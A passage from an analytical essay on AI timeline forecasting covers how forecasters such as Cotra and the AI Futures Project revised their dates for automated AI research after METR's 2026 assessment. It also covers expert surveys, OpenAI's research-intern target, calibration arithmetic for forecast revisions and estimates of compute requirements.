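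Economic trends can support very different dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates from about $20 billion of revenue at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1x a year, to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. At 2x a year, the same calculation would give 2038. Revenue has since grown faster than 4.1x a year, which counts against Erdil so far, but his case depends on what happens when AI spending becomes a large share of the economy.

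### Cotra's second thoughts

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In March, she revised the forecast and wrote that she had underestimated AI again.

She traced the mistake to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the average since 2019. Starting from five hours, this gives 20 by the end of the year, and she had added a little to allow for faster recent growth. The doubling time since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the one for 2025 alone 54. She thought she would have done better to look only at the previous year.

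Relying on a long-run average can produce revisions in one direction for years. The average lags behind when a trend speeds up, so the forecaster keeps underestimating the trend until the speed-up ends. However, METR's November figure, which comes from harder tasks, falls within her January range, so her correction may have gone too far.

Her January forecasts also included a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2026. She defined full automation as a company being able to fire all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect AI sooner than she does, told her that 10 percent seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she again thought 10 percent was about right, because she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation by then.

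### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project made its latest revision mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7x speed-up from AI from that assessment. The probability of such a speed-up in the project's August model was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

They estimated new dates for an SAR in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. They also took the simulations from their existing model that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, which give a median date of February 2027.

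The February date deserves the least weight because few simulations pass the filter, and those that do must combine unusually fast settings. If METR's estimate is too high, the date will therefore be much too early. The dates moved later when the group also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May.

Others revised their views on the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks many people were making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. This criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic had said in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed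 of its research.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are now updating too quickly. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation for the acceleration, but not experiment compute. If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI. Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more compute, since experiments are worth more when researchers get through them faster.

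Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers close to 12 times as fast, the figure that informal staff polls gave in October. Even a 7x speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the newest models, which implies a speed-up of 1.3x.

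That comparison understates the total uplift, because OpenAI's researchers would have used GPT-5.2 instead, which was already useful for coding. The objection about experiment compute is harder to answer while most of METR's evidence remains private. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A large revision was reasonable, but the evidence does not justify much confidence in 2027.

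### Expert surveys and company targets

Surveys of researchers have given much later dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a 2023 survey of AI academics put the median for AGI at 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The same organisers' 2022 survey had given 2060 and 2164, so the two medians moved earlier by 13 and 48 years.

The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year for a given probability. Two definitions of nearly the same thing, machines that can do all human work, produced dates 69 years apart. The surveys shifted in the same direction as Cotra's revision, but the shift is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. In late 2025, an aggregate of two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030.

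AI companies have named the earliest dates. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave that a probability of about 6 percent. In April the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respected still expected automated AI R&D earlier than its own forecast. It gave their views a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could.

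OpenAI set a target that outsiders can partly check. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the September target for an intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the March 2028 date for an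 automated researcher, although its chief scientist hoped for a slowdown.

OpenAI met its target on time, but only in a loose sense, because the definition sets no success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that later, in November, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. An agent that fails at more than half of those is unlikely to be dependable on tasks that take several days, though researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

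### How AI 2027 has compared with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared actual progress on each measurable quantity with the progress in the scenario, and in February 2026 they estimated that the overall pace was about 65 percent of the scenario's. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

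The result depends on the averaging method. The group's main methods, which sort predictions into categories, gave 58 to 66 percent. Treating every prediction separately, which the group considered a worse guide, gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. With more data, the group raised its estimate to about 75 percent in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Uplift was far behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

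At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Both calculations assume that the pace holds, but the group expects slower growth in compute and hiring to reduce it and automation to increase it.

The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so these grades do not show that those forecasts were too early. If progress continues at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, a Superhuman Coder will arrive later than in the scenario but earlier than Lifland's median of 2030.

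### How an unbiased forecast moves

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

probability now = sum of (chance of each result × probability after seeing it)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030. Suppose also that there is a one in three chance that the next model will be impressive enough to raise this forecast to 50 percent, and that otherwise it will fall to 20 percent. The expected forecast is still 30 percent. The forecaster will probably revise downwards, but by half as much as an upward revision would be. A run of small revisions in one direction is therefore compatible with good calibration, and a test of calibration has to consider the size of the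 revisions as well as their number.

This rule holds for the probability of an event by a fixed deadline. A median date behaves differently, because each year without the event rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median later. Let F(t) be the probability that the forecaster originally gave to arrival by year t. If the event has not happened by year s, and nothing else has changed, the new median m satisfies:

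F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030. If it has not arrived by then, the median moves from 2052 to the old 54th percentile, around 2055. The median shifts more quickly for people who expect AI soon. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance of arrival in each coming year has a median about three years away, and it will still be about three years away next year if AI has not arrived. This person may seem to keep postponing the forecast even though they have not changed their mind.

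Uncertainty may not shrink steadily either. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should on average make it more confident, but that evidence for later dates could make it less confident. Its forecasts spread over more years when the expected date is later, partly because the group expects growth in compute and staff to slow.

### Have the dates moved one way?

Since 2020, the forecasts that began with dates in the 2040s or later have moved much earlier. Cotra's median moved by ten years, the update of Davidson's model also by ten, and the survey medians by 13 and 48. Medians should have drifted slightly later if forecasters had learned nothing, so the original dates were very probably too late.

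People who already expected AI soon have revised their estimates in both directions. Greenblatt's forecasts show this most clearly because they concern one milestone and one deadline. His probability fell during 2025, then rose in 2026 to above its starting level. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2027, although the milestone also changed. The group now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI matching the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's original forecast.

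The table also has fewer independent pieces of evidence than rows. Opus 4.6 influenced Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland within a few weeks, and nearly everyone who changed their mind in November was responding to METR's report. Forecasters also read one another's work. Cotra discussed her November post with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland before publishing it, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland when he chose his uplift inputs in August.

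Grouped by cause, the revisions reduce to about six episodes:

- Cotra's lower bar in 2022
- Davidson's takeoff model in 2023
- the new growth data that Crox used in 2025
- the modelling corrections and smaller-than-expected gains of 2025
- the strong models of early 2026
- METR's report in November

Five of the six revisions moved dates earlier, and one moved them later. If either direction had been equally likely, at least five of the six would have gone the same way 22 percent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias. The sizes are stronger evidence, because the three largest shifts were all towards earlier dates. Those three came from underestimating growth or from changing the milestone.

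Who publishes may add to the impression of a trend. People who expect AI soon have more reason to build detailed forecasts and update them, so the table has many entries from the AI Futures Project and only one from Erdil. Dramatic revisions also attract more readers. The AI Futures Project's plan to publish every quarter, whatever the result, helps reduce this bias, and its December 2025 post did move dates later. Tadepalli complains that people's recent updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who treats Anthropic's acceleration as evidence for earlier dates should also treat OpenAI's lower figures as evidence for later ones.

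In August, the AI Futures Project began assuming in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which made some dates earlier by definition. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had already assumed there would be none. The exact effect on the dates is unknown. In 2025, FutureSearch allowed about a year for government intervention and company setbacks, which gives a sense of the possible size. If governments or companies slow AI down, an SAR could arrive well after 2027 without proving the November forecast wrong.

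Future revisions of the dates cannot be symmetrical, because a median in 2027 can move earlier by only months but later by years or decades. If the milestone does not arrive, this group's next large revisions will be towards later dates. Those revisions alone will not show that the forecast was badly calibrated.

### Have the compute requirements moved one way?

Most published revisions concern dates, so fewer revisions of the compute requirement are available to test. For AI that can do all cognitive tasks, Davidson used 1e36 FLOP in 2023 and GATE used about 3e36 in 2025, both derived from Cotra. Crox's estimate was 2e32 in 2022 FLOP. Converted at 3x a year, that is about 2e33 in 2020 FLOP, nearly three orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure.

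The estimate for an Automated Coder implied by Kokotajlo's inputs fell from about 5e32 2020 FLOP in December 2025 to about 3e31 in April 2026. His August inputs gave a similar figure, or one about 20 times higher if AI was already speeding up progress substantially. The estimates therefore held steady while forecasters based them on the brain, fell when forecasters began to base them on what AI could do, and may have risen since.

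Each larger training run that fails to reach the milestone rules out some low values and so raises the median estimate of the compute required. About 11 to 14 percent of the probability in Cotra's combined distribution lies below 1e30 FLOP. Ruling out those values would raise the median by about one order of magnitude, since each order of magnitude holds five or six percentage points. Crox and Kokotajlo nevertheless lowered their estimates, so they must have found the performance of recent models quite persuasive, though both estimates rest largely on personal judgement.

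The November revision probably changed the requirement much less than the date. Kokotajlo's earlier median for an SAR was the end of 2028. By a rough calculation, if effective compute grows 10.7x a year, that date meant an SAR needed 2.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in November 2026. If progress is 1.7 times as fast, AI would reach that level by February 2028. A new date of September 2027 implies that an SAR needs only about 1.5 orders of magnitude more than the November 2026 level.

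Faster growth therefore accounts for about 10 of the 15 months by which the date moved, and a requirement about five times lower accounts for the rest. The split is rough because both forecasts also allow for further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out which of their model's assumptions had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.
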